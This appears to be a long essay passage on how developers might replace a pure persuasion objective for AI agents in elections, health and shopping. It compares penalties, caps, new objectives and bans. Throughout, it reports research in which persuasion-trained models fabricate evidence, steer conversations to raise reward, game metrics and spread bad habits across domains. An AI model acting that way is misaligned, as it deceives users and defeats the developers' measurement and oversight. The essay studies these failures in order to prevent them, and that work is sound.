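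Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, shows mathematically what such a campaign can achieve. A challenger runs against the status quo, which sits at 0 on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The challenger's policy is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, and only the challenger knows where. The challenger's messages can be vague but must be true. In Titova's main example, the ideal policy is −0.2 for left-wing voters and 0.4 for right-wing voters, and the challenger needs votes from both groups to win.

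Voters dislike a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from their ideal, v. Replacing the status quo with x therefore changes a voter's welfare by

v² − (v − x)² = 2vx − x²

Since x² is never negative, left-wing voters will support the challenger only if they expect x to be negative on average, and right-wing voters only if they expect it to be positive. If all voters hear the same message, they have the same expectation of x, so the two groups never both support the challenger, who therefore has no chance of winning.

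Private messages change this. The challenger tells left-wing voters whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and tells right-wing voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. When both answers are yes, left-wing voters expect x to be −0.1 on average and right-wing voters expect 0.2, which is just enough to persuade each group. The challenger now wins whenever x is between −0.4 and 0.2, which happens 30% of the time. The challenger has not lied, and the voters have drawn correct conclusions from what they heard.

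Something is still wrong, because one group loses. When the challenger wins, x averages −0.1 and x² averages 0.04. The average change in welfare is then:

- Left-wing voters: 2 × (−0.2) × (−0.1) − 0.04 = 0
- Right-wing voters: 2 × 0.4 × (−0.1) − 0.04 = −0.12

Right-wing voters agreed to a range that included policies they would have liked, up to 0.8. But left-wing voters reject any challenger with a policy above 0.2, and that challenger loses. The challenger therefore wins only with the policies in the range that right-wing voters like least.

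Now let x describe a shampoo, with 0 as the customer's usual brand. A customer whose ideal is 0.4 hears that x is between −0.4 and 0.8 and buys a bottle. The purchase does not depend on what other customers do, so the customer gets the shampoo wherever x falls in that range and breaks even on average:

2 × 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.16 = 0

The same true message therefore harms the voter but does not, on average, harm the shopper. This happens because an election combines the choices of people who have heard different things and imposes the result on all of them. This is the best argument against one standard because it does not depend on any theory of what a vote means.

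The answer depends on Titova's assumptions. Only the challenger advertises in her model. She notes that in earlier models with evenly matched candidates, competition revealed all the information, even when the advertising was private. Her voters also care about which option they vote for, not who wins, so they never ask why the other side might support the same challenger. The comparison with shampoo assumes that shoppers account for what a seller leaves out. Real shoppers may not, since warnings and labels made little difference in the bookshop experiment.

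The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that shoppers have another protection. They buy the same things repeatedly and learn from bad purchases, whereas citizens rarely see any result of their own opinions on national affairs. He thought people put more disciplined effort into a game of bridge than into a political problem because the game exposes their mistakes at once. He offered observations but no measurements, and he conceded that repeated assertion sells goods better than argument does. Still, a developer can check the difference he identified, which is whether people see the results of their decisions.

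Much of health is also harder to judge from experience than shampoo is. Schumpeter observed that generations of people suffered from poor hygiene without connecting their illnesses to their habits. A patient who buys a useless supplement may likewise never find out that it did nothing. One-sided truths are therefore more dangerous in selling such a supplement than in selling shampoo, even though no vote is involved.

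Titova recommends publishing all campaign advertisements because, in her model, voters who share the same information collectively make the right choice. This special rule for elections would leave R in place, but it would work only if voters learned what the campaign had told other people. An archive of a million private conversations would not inform them unless journalists or rivals searched it and reported what they found.

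### Chilled speech, protected incumbents and unclear boundaries

A special rule for politics could still do more harm than the problem it addresses, for example by discouraging legitimate speech. In a discussion of Coase, Geoffrey Stone recounts the fear among defenders of free speech that a government left to itself "would suppress ideas that should be put into circulation". A developer afraid of penalties might make its agents avoid politics entirely, and voters would lose a useful source of answers.

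This is a good reason to avoid vague bans and to keep governments from writing the objective. It is a weaker reason for a developer to keep R, because an agent with another objective can still argue for the candidate, and the candidate can still speak elsewhere. American law also distinguishes between a government's rules and a company's. Archer and colleagues mention a 2014 Supreme Court decision that struck down, on free speech grounds, a cap on a person's total contributions to federal candidates and parties. That decision restricts governments, but if a few companies supplied most agents, their private rules could narrow debate almost as much as a law. The rules should therefore govern how an agent persuades and leave it free to defend any lawful position.

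Another worry is that special rules would favour incumbents, who are already well known and often help to write the rules. Coase gives the example of British newspapers, which supported the BBC's monopoly. He thought they did so mainly because they feared that commercial stations would compete for advertising. The newspapers also helped to restrict the BBC, which at first could not broadcast news before 7 p.m.

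In Titova's example, publishing all advertisements cuts the challenger's chances from 30% to zero, but it removes only wins that voters would have denied the challenger if they had all had the same information. In her simplest case, where voters on one side can decide the election alone, the challenger does just as well with public messages as with private ones. Publication therefore hurts only challengers who depend on telling different groups different things. Other rules might be less fair. For example, a limit on the number of conversations could hurt a newcomer more than a well-known incumbent.

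A remaining worry is that people will dispute whether a conversation about vaccine mandates is political, just as they dispute which advertisements express opinions. Facebook staff preferred rules that ignored content, and a universal floor has the same appeal. But it does not end such disputes, because people also disagree about what is misleading. The harm from a wrong label depends on how much the rules differ. If the floor applies everywhere and the civic rule only adds a requirement to publish, mislabelling a conversation about vaccines as civic reduces privacy somewhat and adds some paperwork. If the civic rule is a ban, the same mistake leaves a parent without an answer. This is a reason to keep the additional rule small, but not to do without one.

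### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could show some voters only the messages meant for their own group, show others everything the campaign sent to anyone, and compare support for the candidate. If support hardly differed, private tailoring would matter less than Titova's model suggests, and the case for one standard would be stronger. Researchers could also test whether challengers do worse under a new rule, whether agents start refusing to answer harmless political questions, and whether buyers discover their mistakes.

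Other disagreements are about values. No experiment can show whether citizens owe one another a judgement about the common good, as republicans believe and Freiman doubts, or how much an honest persuader may leave out. Brennan and Jaworski's claim that good consequences should override a custom's meaning is also a value judgement, although the consequences themselves are a question of fact.

A developer can act on the factual part without taking sides on the rest. If a campaign wins by keeping voters from learning what it promised other people, selfish voters are harmed too, so even someone who thinks people may vote as selfishly as they like has reason to object.

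## Choose between a limit, a new objective and a ban

An objection to R affects the agent only when a developer puts it into a form that training can use. The developer can penalize the agent for harm, cap the amount of harm, give the agent a different objective, or refuse the task. The same agent can send quite different messages depending on which option the developer chooses.

### The four forms

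As before, R is the share of people who take the desired action. R(m) is that share when the agent uses message m, and F(m) is how often the message contains a false claim. F(m) can lie between 0 and 1 because the agent rewords the message for each person.

A penalty subtracts harm from success, so the agent maximises

R(m) − λF(m)

The developer sets λ, a fixed weight that determines how much false claims count against success. At λ = 0.5, one extra point of success offsets two extra points of false claims.

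A cap is a constraint in the strict sense. The agent maximises R(m) only among messages that satisfy

F(m) ≤ d

where d is the highest rate of false claims that the developer will accept.

A new objective replaces R with another quantity, U(m), which the agent maximises. Under a ban, the developer lists forbidden tasks and the agent declines them, however well a message would score on R, F or U.

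Researchers already use penalties and caps to train language models. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to maximise expected helpfulness while keeping expected harm below a cap that the user sets. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) converts this cap into a penalty and applies it while the model is writing.

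### Three messages and a fourth

Suppose the candidate's agent can choose between three messages. The figures are imaginary, but they follow the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found in real conversations.

| Message | Success, R | False claims, F | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 0.498 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
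| B | 53% | 4% | 0.522 | 0.510 | 0.450 |
| C | 56% | 15% | 0.530 | 0.485 | 0.260 |

An agent that simply maximises R sends C. A cap of 5% rules out C, so the agent sends B, the more successful of the two that remain. Under a penalty, the agent sends C at λ = 0.2, B at λ = 0.5 and A at λ = 2. It switches from C to B at λ = 0.03/0.11, or about 0.27, and from B to A at λ = 1.

A developer can explain a 5% cap to a client or a regulator, who can then check whether the agent meets it. Explaining why λ should be 0.5 is much harder, and nobody can tell from λ alone how often the agent will say something false, because that also depends on which messages are available.

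Now add message D, which sets out both candidates' positions before making the case for the client. Let U be the share of people who can then state both positions correctly:

| Message | Success, R | False claims, F | Can state both positions, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| B | 53% | 4% | 31% |
| C | 56% | 15% | 22% |
| D | 45% | 1% | 60% |

An agent that maximises U sends D. No penalty or cap on false claims would produce D, because A is just as accurate and wins more votes. Any cap that allows D also allows A, and A scores five points higher than D at every value of λ. If D contained no false claims, a penalty above λ = 5 would make the agent choose it, but only for its accuracy, and the agent would still have no reason to teach voters anything.

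D lowers the candidate's success by 11 points compared with C, while the 5% cap lowers it by only three. The developer could guarantee the candidate an R of at least 45% by maximising U only among messages that meet that minimum. If the candidate insisted on 50%, the agent would send A, and the share of voters who could state both positions would fall from 60% to 34%. These figures do not show what U should measure in a real election.

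### Why a penalty is not a soft version of a cap

A developer can't always find a λ that gives the same result as a cap. In the example, any λ between 0.27 and 1 gives the same result as the 5% cap. But if B succeeded with 51% of people instead of 53%, the cap would still select B, while no value of λ would lead the agent to send it. The penalty would select C when λ is below about 0.43 and A when it is above. At 0.43, A and C both score 0.496 and B scores 0.493.

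Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, prove that this can happen in general when the trade-off between an objective and a requirement has an awkward shape. They also show that a suitable λ can be hard to find even when one exists. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalties across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that worked.

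Their alternative is to let λ change during training. It rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model stays within it. The developer chooses only the limit and how fast λ moves. Of the 20 speeds tested, 15 reached the target. At the target, the model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement.

Ramirez and colleagues' objection about accountability matters most for persuasion. If a developer raises a cap on false claims from 5% to 10%, people can see that a rule has been relaxed. Lowering the penalty weight λ from 0.5 to 0.2 does much the same but looks like routine tuning. They still prefer penalties for things that a developer merely wants to discourage, where any sharp line would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that a model can meet a cap on its training data and break it in use.

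A cap usually applies to an average, so an agent can exceed it for some people. The agent in the example could send C to one person in 11 and B to everyone else. Its average rate of false claims would be exactly 5%, and its success would rise from 53% to about 53.3%. The people who received C would still face false claims 15% of the time, and the agent would gain most by sending C to the people who trust it most.

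*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty that applies only above the threshold. With a 5% threshold, C would score 0.56 − 0.10λ and B would keep its full 0.53, so every λ above 0.3 selects B. This makes λ much easier to choose, but the method still controls average harm, not the harm in each reply. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead sets a limit for each training example and penalizes the model for any excess. This suits the frightened patient better, because one message that presents a supplement as a substitute for chemotherapy could be fatal, even if messages are accurate on average.

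### Penalties in a persuasion experiment

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested several of these limits on agents trained to persuade. They used 1,221 criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince another model, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. It could use only a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify invented evidence fairly reliably. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the change in the juror's belief:

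final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt

After 100 training steps, the smaller of the two main models shifted a sceptical juror's belief by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.49. Fabricated claims rose from about one to more than six per trial. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the model was not rewarded for choosing them over fabrication.

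The researchers achieved the best balance between persuasion and honesty when they combined three measures. They told the model which tactics were acceptable, trained it briefly on honest examples and subtracted reward for misconduct. Training the model to recognise fabrications did not reliably make it more honest.

These results are a problem for any honesty rule that relies on what the agent believes. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at spotting the fabrications. An agent trained on R may therefore come to believe some of what it makes up, so the developer has to measure F against the evidence.

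In the experiment, the same AI model played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used. Real people may respond differently. False claims had no clear advantage over true ones in the political experiments, so a cap may disadvantage the candidate less than these trials suggest.

### Rewards that depend on the subject

A developer with several kinds of client may want one agent to use R for shopping and U for politics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this creates a new problem if the agent can influence what the conversation is about. Let s be the state of the conversation, c its context, and r(s, c) the reward for one turn. Over a conversation of T turns, the agent earns

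r(s₁, c₁) + r(s₂, c₂) + … + r(s_T, c_T)

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each shopping turn and 0.2 for each political turn, perhaps because teaching someone two candidates' positions is harder than selling shampoo. If a user splits ten turns equally between the two subjects, the agent's total reward is 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 6. If the agent can keep all ten turns on shopping by steering the user away from politics, the total is 10. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. Training reinforces whatever raises the total, so even an agent with no dislike of politics can learn to change the subject to shampoo when a user asks about tax.

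Rescaling the rewards helps only on average. Suppose the developer adjusts them so that a typical political turn earns 1, the same as a shopping turn. With a user who is hard to teach, a political turn might earn only 0.5, so the agent gets 7.5 from an even split and 10 from shopping alone. With a user who learns quickly, a political turn would earn more than 1, so the agent could increase its reward by bringing up politics uninvited.

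A ban can strengthen the agent's incentive to steer the user. If the agent earns nothing when it declines a political request, the evenly split conversation earns a reward of only 5, and steering the user back to shopping doubles it. Steering might be acceptable if the user wanted campaign propaganda, but not if the user asked how to register to vote and got an advertisement instead.

Developers can avoid the problem by scoring each reply separately and taking the subject as given. The agent then gets no credit for later shopping turns. But it also has less reason to ask a question that would improve a later answer, so this approach is a poor fit for long conversations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think rewards that depend on context may be good enough for systems with a narrow scope. They are more worried about general assistants that work across many subjects and can plan ahead.

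### Leaving different conversations incomparable

For those assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving up the single total. They define a schedule as a list of contexts and when each begins, such as five turns of shopping followed by five of politics. The agent ranks all conversations that share a schedule but has no preference between conversations with different schedules.

Within the evenly split schedule, for example, the agent would prefer a conversation worth 6 to one worth 5, so it would still try to do well on both subjects. But it would have no preference between the split conversation worth 6 and ten turns of shopping worth 10. This differs from valuing the two equally, because then a slightly better sale would make the agent prefer shopping. When it cannot compare them, a better sale makes no difference, and the agent has nothing to gain by changing the subject.

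Nobody has yet shown how to build this into a large assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's work on AI systems that do not resist being switched off, and they say it may not be possible to apply his training method to changes of context. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a later version by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid. The agents could make an episode longer by pressing a button. The researchers rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time available, but also for being neutral between lengths. They measured neutrality as

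−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability that the episode has length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that an agent with such neutrality will choose at random between a short episode and a long one even when the long one offers far more coins. There is no limit to how much it can lose this way.

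In a conversation, an agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to drop politics would be perfectly neutral by this measure, but it would still be making a choice that the user should make. A developer wants the agent to leave the subject to the user, and rewarding it for choosing evenly does not teach it to do so.

Another approach is to base the reward on something the agent cannot change. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) considers a system that selects social media posts and may learn to change users' opinions so that they click more. It suggests rewarding the system for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions does not increase the reward. A developer could similarly score the agent on the subjects that the user would have raised unprompted, if a model could predict them well. However, in *Path-Specific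 Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing a simulated recommender's incentive to manipulate preferences did not guarantee safety when the preferences were unstable.

### Whether training in one domain spreads to others

Training the agent on R for shampoo could affect how it talks about elections, even if it never changes the subject, because the same model handles both. Wei and colleagues tested for this kind of spread by having the models trained only as prosecutors persuade a buyer to view a house and a patient to follow nutrition advice. The models fabricated substantially more in both settings than they had before training, and the larger model's count more than doubled. There were only 28 nutrition cases. All three settings were also persuasion games with a similar structure, so the results do not show whether the models would become less honest when nobody had asked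 them to persuade.

A habit that was harmless in its original domain can also spread. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models on sound advice about sharing research data and open-source code. The models then began recommending that companies keep or share people's private data. The share of their answers about privacy that were misaligned rose from between 0.2% and 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%. In another test, training models on ordinary questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you fear a flat tyre, made them more willing to say which groups of job applicants an employer should avoid.

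Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarities in how the models represent the two kinds of question internally. This is worrying for the persuasion agent, since "Which shampoo should I buy?" and "Which candidate should I vote for?" have much the same form. Nobody has tested that pair, but a habit of recommending the client's product could plausibly carry over to recommending a candidate.

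Bad behaviour learned in one area does not always spread to others. Much of the research on this concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, so tests on small models may miss the problem. Stopping the training early avoided it while preserving 93% of the intended skill on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

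The spread can also be hard to see. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the researchers' general questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. An agent trained on dishonest sales talk and honest examples of everything else might similarly pass a general safety test and then mislead a voter who asked about the price of groceries.

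Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual training with conversations about health in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026). It did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception, than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, and significantly worse on one. Rewarding the vaccine agent for honesty might therefore also make the candidate's agent more honest, although honesty did not conflict with a client's success in these conversations.

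Developers cannot yet predict well how training a model to show one trait will change its other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained or prompted models to show one of 24 traits and measured the others. The other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the target. Training for cooperation, for example, made models more willing to help with harmful requests. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the effects of fine-tuning. Running the same fine-tuning on other models gave a better forecast, with a correlation of 0.71, so a developer could learn something from a trial run on another model.

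General safety training does not dependably fix the problem. In the privacy test by Bakman and colleagues, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it, while 50 examples about privacy brought it back down to its original level. *ContextLift* (2026) reduced the spread of bad behaviour by adding safety examples that began with a sentence describing a situation. The behaviour almost disappeared in settings that only resembled the training data, but its rate stayed above 90% in the original domain.

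A developer who keeps R for shopping should therefore include civic and health examples in the same training and test each domain separately, as Akbulut and colleagues advise for manipulation. Using a separate model for each domain would prevent the spread, but the system that selects which model answers would sometimes choose the wrong one.

### When each form fits

A penalty suits faults that are matters of degree. For example, a shampoo advertisement can be too long or a little too enthusiastic, but a bit more of either may be worth accepting for a better result. A penalty allows that trade-off without anyone having to define exactly where enthusiasm becomes unacceptable.

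A limit suits false claims in all three domains because people can state it and check it. Spread between domains is a reason not to confine it to politics. Where a single message could do serious damage, as with the frightened patient, the limit should apply to each message. But a limit works only on harms that someone has thought to measure. In the example, the agent that sent B met its limit on false claims and still left more than two-thirds of voters unable to state both positions.

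A new objective is worth the trouble when R measures the wrong thing. For a shampoo firm, an honest sale is close to what everyone involved wants, so replacing R would help little. For a candidate, D and A are equally honest, and only a different objective gives the agent a reason to send D. The new objective needs its own limit on false claims. It is safest in an agent that handles only politics, because an agent with several objectives may learn to favor whichever subject earns the most reward.

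A ban suits tasks that would be unacceptable whatever the system said, such as paying people not to vote. A temporary ban also makes sense when the developer cannot yet measure the harm well enough to limit it. If only one company banned political persuasion, the ban would achieve little. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign that the company turned away could build its own agent without any limit.

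## Write the objective for politics, health and shopping

A developer who drops R, the share of people who do what the client wants, has to replace it. For the candidate's agent, one option was the share of voters who can state both candidates' positions. But the developer needs a reason to reward that rather than, say, how much voters enjoyed the conversation. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) suggests where to look for a reason by arguing that the norms of a conversation depend on its aim, its subject and the standards by which people judge what others say in it.

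### What the conversation is for

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start by distinguishing the things people do with words. Someone who says "It's raining" makes an assertion, which is good if it is true. Someone who says "Book an appointment" gives a directive, which is meant to make the listener act. A directive succeeds if it persuades the listener, but it is valuable only if the listener has reason to pursue the goal. R measures only success, so a booking counts even when it is for a girl who should not have the vaccine. A better objective has to reflect the listener's reasons for acting, which differ between a clinic, a shop and an election.

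Their comparison of science with democracy shows how much norms can differ. Scientists talk in order to explain, predict or control things in the world, so they mostly exchange assertions and judge them by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. These qualities can conflict. For example, a straight line through data is easier to grasp than a complicated curve but may fit less well. They also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

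Democratic discussion aims to let people who disagree cooperate in public life. Everyone has equal standing to influence the decision, including people who know little about the subject. Citizens talk about their needs, their identities and the good of the community as well as about facts, so truth cannot be the only standard. Sincerity, willingness to give reasons and civility also count. The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun describes civility as communicating respect, tolerance and consideration. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted obscene and inflammatory messages on Twitter that would have been uncivil even if accurate.

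Theories of democracy differ on how strict these norms are. On the liberal view that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe, democracy is a way of adding up individual interests, and there are few limits on what people may say. On the republican view, which Sandel defends, citizens should seek the common good, and the norms are stricter. On the strictest versions, citizens may offer only reasons that rest on assumptions the whole population shares. Both views rule out insults, threats and deliberate attempts to subvert public discussion.

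A developer can replace R without deciding between the liberal and republican views, because on both views voters need to know what the candidates propose. On the liberal view, they need this to pick the candidate who serves their interests, and on the republican view, to judge what would be good for everyone. In both cases, this knowledge is worth more to voters than an enjoyable chat.

### The same subject in different roles

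Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss creative writing as their third domain and leave out medicine and shopping. They also warn that the right norms depend on the audience and the technology's role. Professional rules already vary in this way. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) compares what honesty requires of doctors and lawyers. British guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. American lawyers may not knowingly mislead a court, even when the truth would hurt their client.

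Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to align each AI system with the standards of its role, and they think developers partly do so already. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score, because shoppers usually know how to weigh quality against cost. When a person faces a hard choice, the researchers want a general assistant to admit that it does not know which option is better, help the person understand the options and leave the decision to them.

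### Three draft objectives

The draft objectives below are for an agent that advises people. Each has two measures, because an agent can raise its score on any single measure without doing what the objective asks.

| Domain | Objective | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Help voters choose the candidate they judge best, knowing what each one proposes | Share who can state each candidate's position on the issue they care about most | Share who keep their choice after reading the other side's reply |
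| Health | Improve patients' health through decisions that they understand and feel free to refuse | Share of suitable patients who complete the treatment | Share who can explain its main benefit, its main risk and the alternative a week later |
| Shopping | Help shoppers find a product that meets the need they came with, at a price they would accept if they knew the alternatives | Share who keep the product after learning what the adviser earned from the sale | Fit between the product and the need that the shopper wrote down beforehand |

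The political measures don't include who wins the vote. But an agent can still game the first measure by drilling voters on one memorised sentence per candidate, or by describing the rival's policy correctly but in the least attractive words. Varying the questions and letting both campaigns approve the correct answers would make this harder.

The second political measure rewards an agent for talking to people who are unlikely to change their minds. Suppose 95% of committed supporters keep their choice after reading the reply, but only 60% of undecided voters do. The agent scores 77.5% if the two groups are the same size. If it drives away half of the undecided voters, committed supporters make up two-thirds of those who remain and the score rises to 83.3%, although nobody has learned anything. The developer can prevent this by assigning voters to the agent at random and following up with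 everyone assigned, including those who leave.

In health, the agent could raise the completion rate by pressing reluctant patients, or by classifying them as unsuitable so that they aren't counted. A clinician should therefore decide who is suitable before the conversation starts. The agent could also coach patients to repeat a phrase about risk without understanding it, which is a reason to have someone else ask them about the risk in different words.

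The two health measures conflict when a well-informed patient refuses. One solution is to count a treatment only if the patient also passes the test of understanding:

H = (patients who complete the treatment and can explain it) / (suitable patients)

Suppose one agent persuades 71 of 1,000 parents to vaccinate, 40 of whom can explain the decision, while another persuades 60, 54 of whom can explain it. The first agent scores higher on R (0.071 to 0.060), but the second scores higher on H (0.054 to 0.040). An agent trained on H still has a reason to argue for vaccination, but no reason to rush parents past their questions.

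Shoppers may keep a bad purchase because returning it isn't worthwhile, so the share who keep a product can make the agent look better than it is. Under the draft, shoppers are questioned after disclosure because some readers in the bookshop experiment gave up their books only when they learned about the sponsorship. The agent can raise the score for fit by changing the need, for instance by persuading someone who came for a dandruff shampoo that they really want shinier hair. Writing the need down first prevents this. An agent could also recommend an expensive product that meets every conceivable need, so whoever judges the fit should consider the price.

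The shampoo firm's own agent is a seller, not an adviser, so it can keep R under limits on false and misleading claims.

### Separating goals from rules

An objective such as "improve patients' health" does not specify what an agent should write. Patients know which outcomes they want but often don't know which replies lead to them. So in *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), about 600 Americans helped set goals for how a chatbot should answer questions about mental health. Seven experts refined the goals and wrote rules for achieving them.

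Each rule has a weight, which is the share of experts who expect it to help with the goals minus the share who expect it to do harm, averaged over the goals. A grading model then marks how well a reply follows each rule, from −1 to 1, and the final score is the weighted average. If a reply follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores

(0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5

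These scores agreed closely with the experts' ratings on 65 replies (r = 0.84), which is good evidence that a machine can apply the experts' rules. But Konya and colleagues did not check whether people who got high-scoring replies became healthier, and the rules' average weight was only 0.35.

Public support for the final goals was between 96% and 98%, partly because the procedure kept a goal only if more than 75% of participants supported it. This filter may do little harm in health, but in politics it would discard most of what people with rival views of democracy disagree about. Near-unanimous support would then show only that the remaining goals were uncontroversial.

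### When one side's claim is false

An agent that advises voters should treat the candidates fairly and state the facts accurately. When a candidate says something false, the distinction that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw between kinds of utterance removes most of the conflict between these duties. Suppose a candidate says crime has doubled and the city should therefore hire more police, while the records show that crime has fallen. "Crime has doubled" is an assertion, and the agent should correct it. Whether the city should hire more police depends partly on what people value, so the agent should give both sides' reasons without taking a side.

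The agent can treat people as equals without giving every claim equal respect. If one candidate makes ten false statements and the other makes two, fair treatment means correcting the first candidate ten times and the second twice. An agent rewarded for correcting both equally often would have to ignore eight false statements or invent eight faults. Instead, it should require the same amount of evidence before calling any claim false. The knowledge test should also cover both what the candidate said and what the records show, because otherwise the agent could score well by teaching voters the false claim.

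Fairness is harder to measure than accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, so more than half failed without containing a factual error. Reasonable people may dispute many of those verdicts, and a developer who trained an agent on them would be adopting Forum AI's idea of balance.

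### A campaign's agent and a general assistant

The candidate's own agent cannot be neutral, because its job is to argue for the candidate. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, explain why it can still be honest. They call an act honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person reason to trust the actor to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. A professional footballer who says nothing when the referee wrongly awards a penalty does not usually breach anyone's trust, because the professional game relies on referees. In a park game with no referee, the players rely on one another to own up.

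A campaign's agent is like the professional footballer, because voters know whose side it is on and expect rivals and journalists to supply what it leaves out. A general assistant is closer to the friend in the park, since people who ask it for help do not expect it to be working for somebody else. Unlike a professional football match, however, a private conversation has no referee, which is another reason for a campaign to publish what its agent tells people.

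Even a partisan agent should answer voters' questions directly. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues borrow an example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. Mary truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. An agent would mislead a voter in the same way if the voter asked whether the candidate will raise fuel tax and the agent said only that the candidate voted against an increase last year.

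The campaign will not pay for an agent that is indifferent to who wins. A compromise is to reward the agent only for votes the candidate keeps after voters read the rival's reply. In an imaginary example, the most deceptive of the earlier messages wins 56% of voters but keeps only 41% after the reply, while the message that sets out both positions wins 45% and keeps 44%. With this reward, the agent would send the balanced message, and the candidate would get more votes from it on election day. The agent could cheat by misrepresenting the rival's reply in advance, so it would still need a limit on false claims.

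A general assistant faces a different difficulty when a user asks for tactical advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Anthropic's assistant Claude how to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican running for mayor. Claude advised her to vote for Karen Bass, the incumbent, rather than Nithya Raman, a council member. Claude did not need to be neutral about Pratt, because the voter had chosen the goal herself, but it did need to get the tactics right. The top two candidates advanced to the final round, so the way to keep Pratt out was to support whichever woman was more likely to finish behind him, which meant Raman if Bass was safely ahead. Both women finished ahead of Pratt. A better answer would have explained the top-two rule, shown the latest polls and left the choice to the voter.

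Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think the roles of AI systems are so loosely defined that nobody can be sure which norms of honesty apply to them. They also doubt that the word "honesty" applies to a system unless it makes sense to treat that system as a person. A developer can avoid that question by writing down the role and asking what an honest person would do in it.

### Persuading parents without misleading them

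A health department may argue for vaccination, because parents have good reason to protect their children from cancer. It can tell a parent how common the disease is, answer her fears and make booking easy. But which details it may leave out depends on how she will use the answer. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that a speaker has to consider whether the listener would rely on a claim whose evidence is too weak for the stakes. "The vaccine is safe" may be an honest answer to most parents, but not to one who has just mentioned her daughter's severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose.

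The doctor's exception does not excuse the campaign's silence either. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi explain that the exception exists to protect the patient from serious harm caused by the information itself. A parent who learns about a rare side effect and decides to wait has not suffered that kind of harm, though the department has lost a booking.

*Positive Alignment* (2026), by contrast, argues that the standards of a role may sometimes override what people prefer. A health agent could use that idea to justify pressing a parent "for her own good". But the paper also insists on respect for users' autonomy and warns against targeting them for persuasion, so a campaign that accepts this has to let an informed parent refuse.

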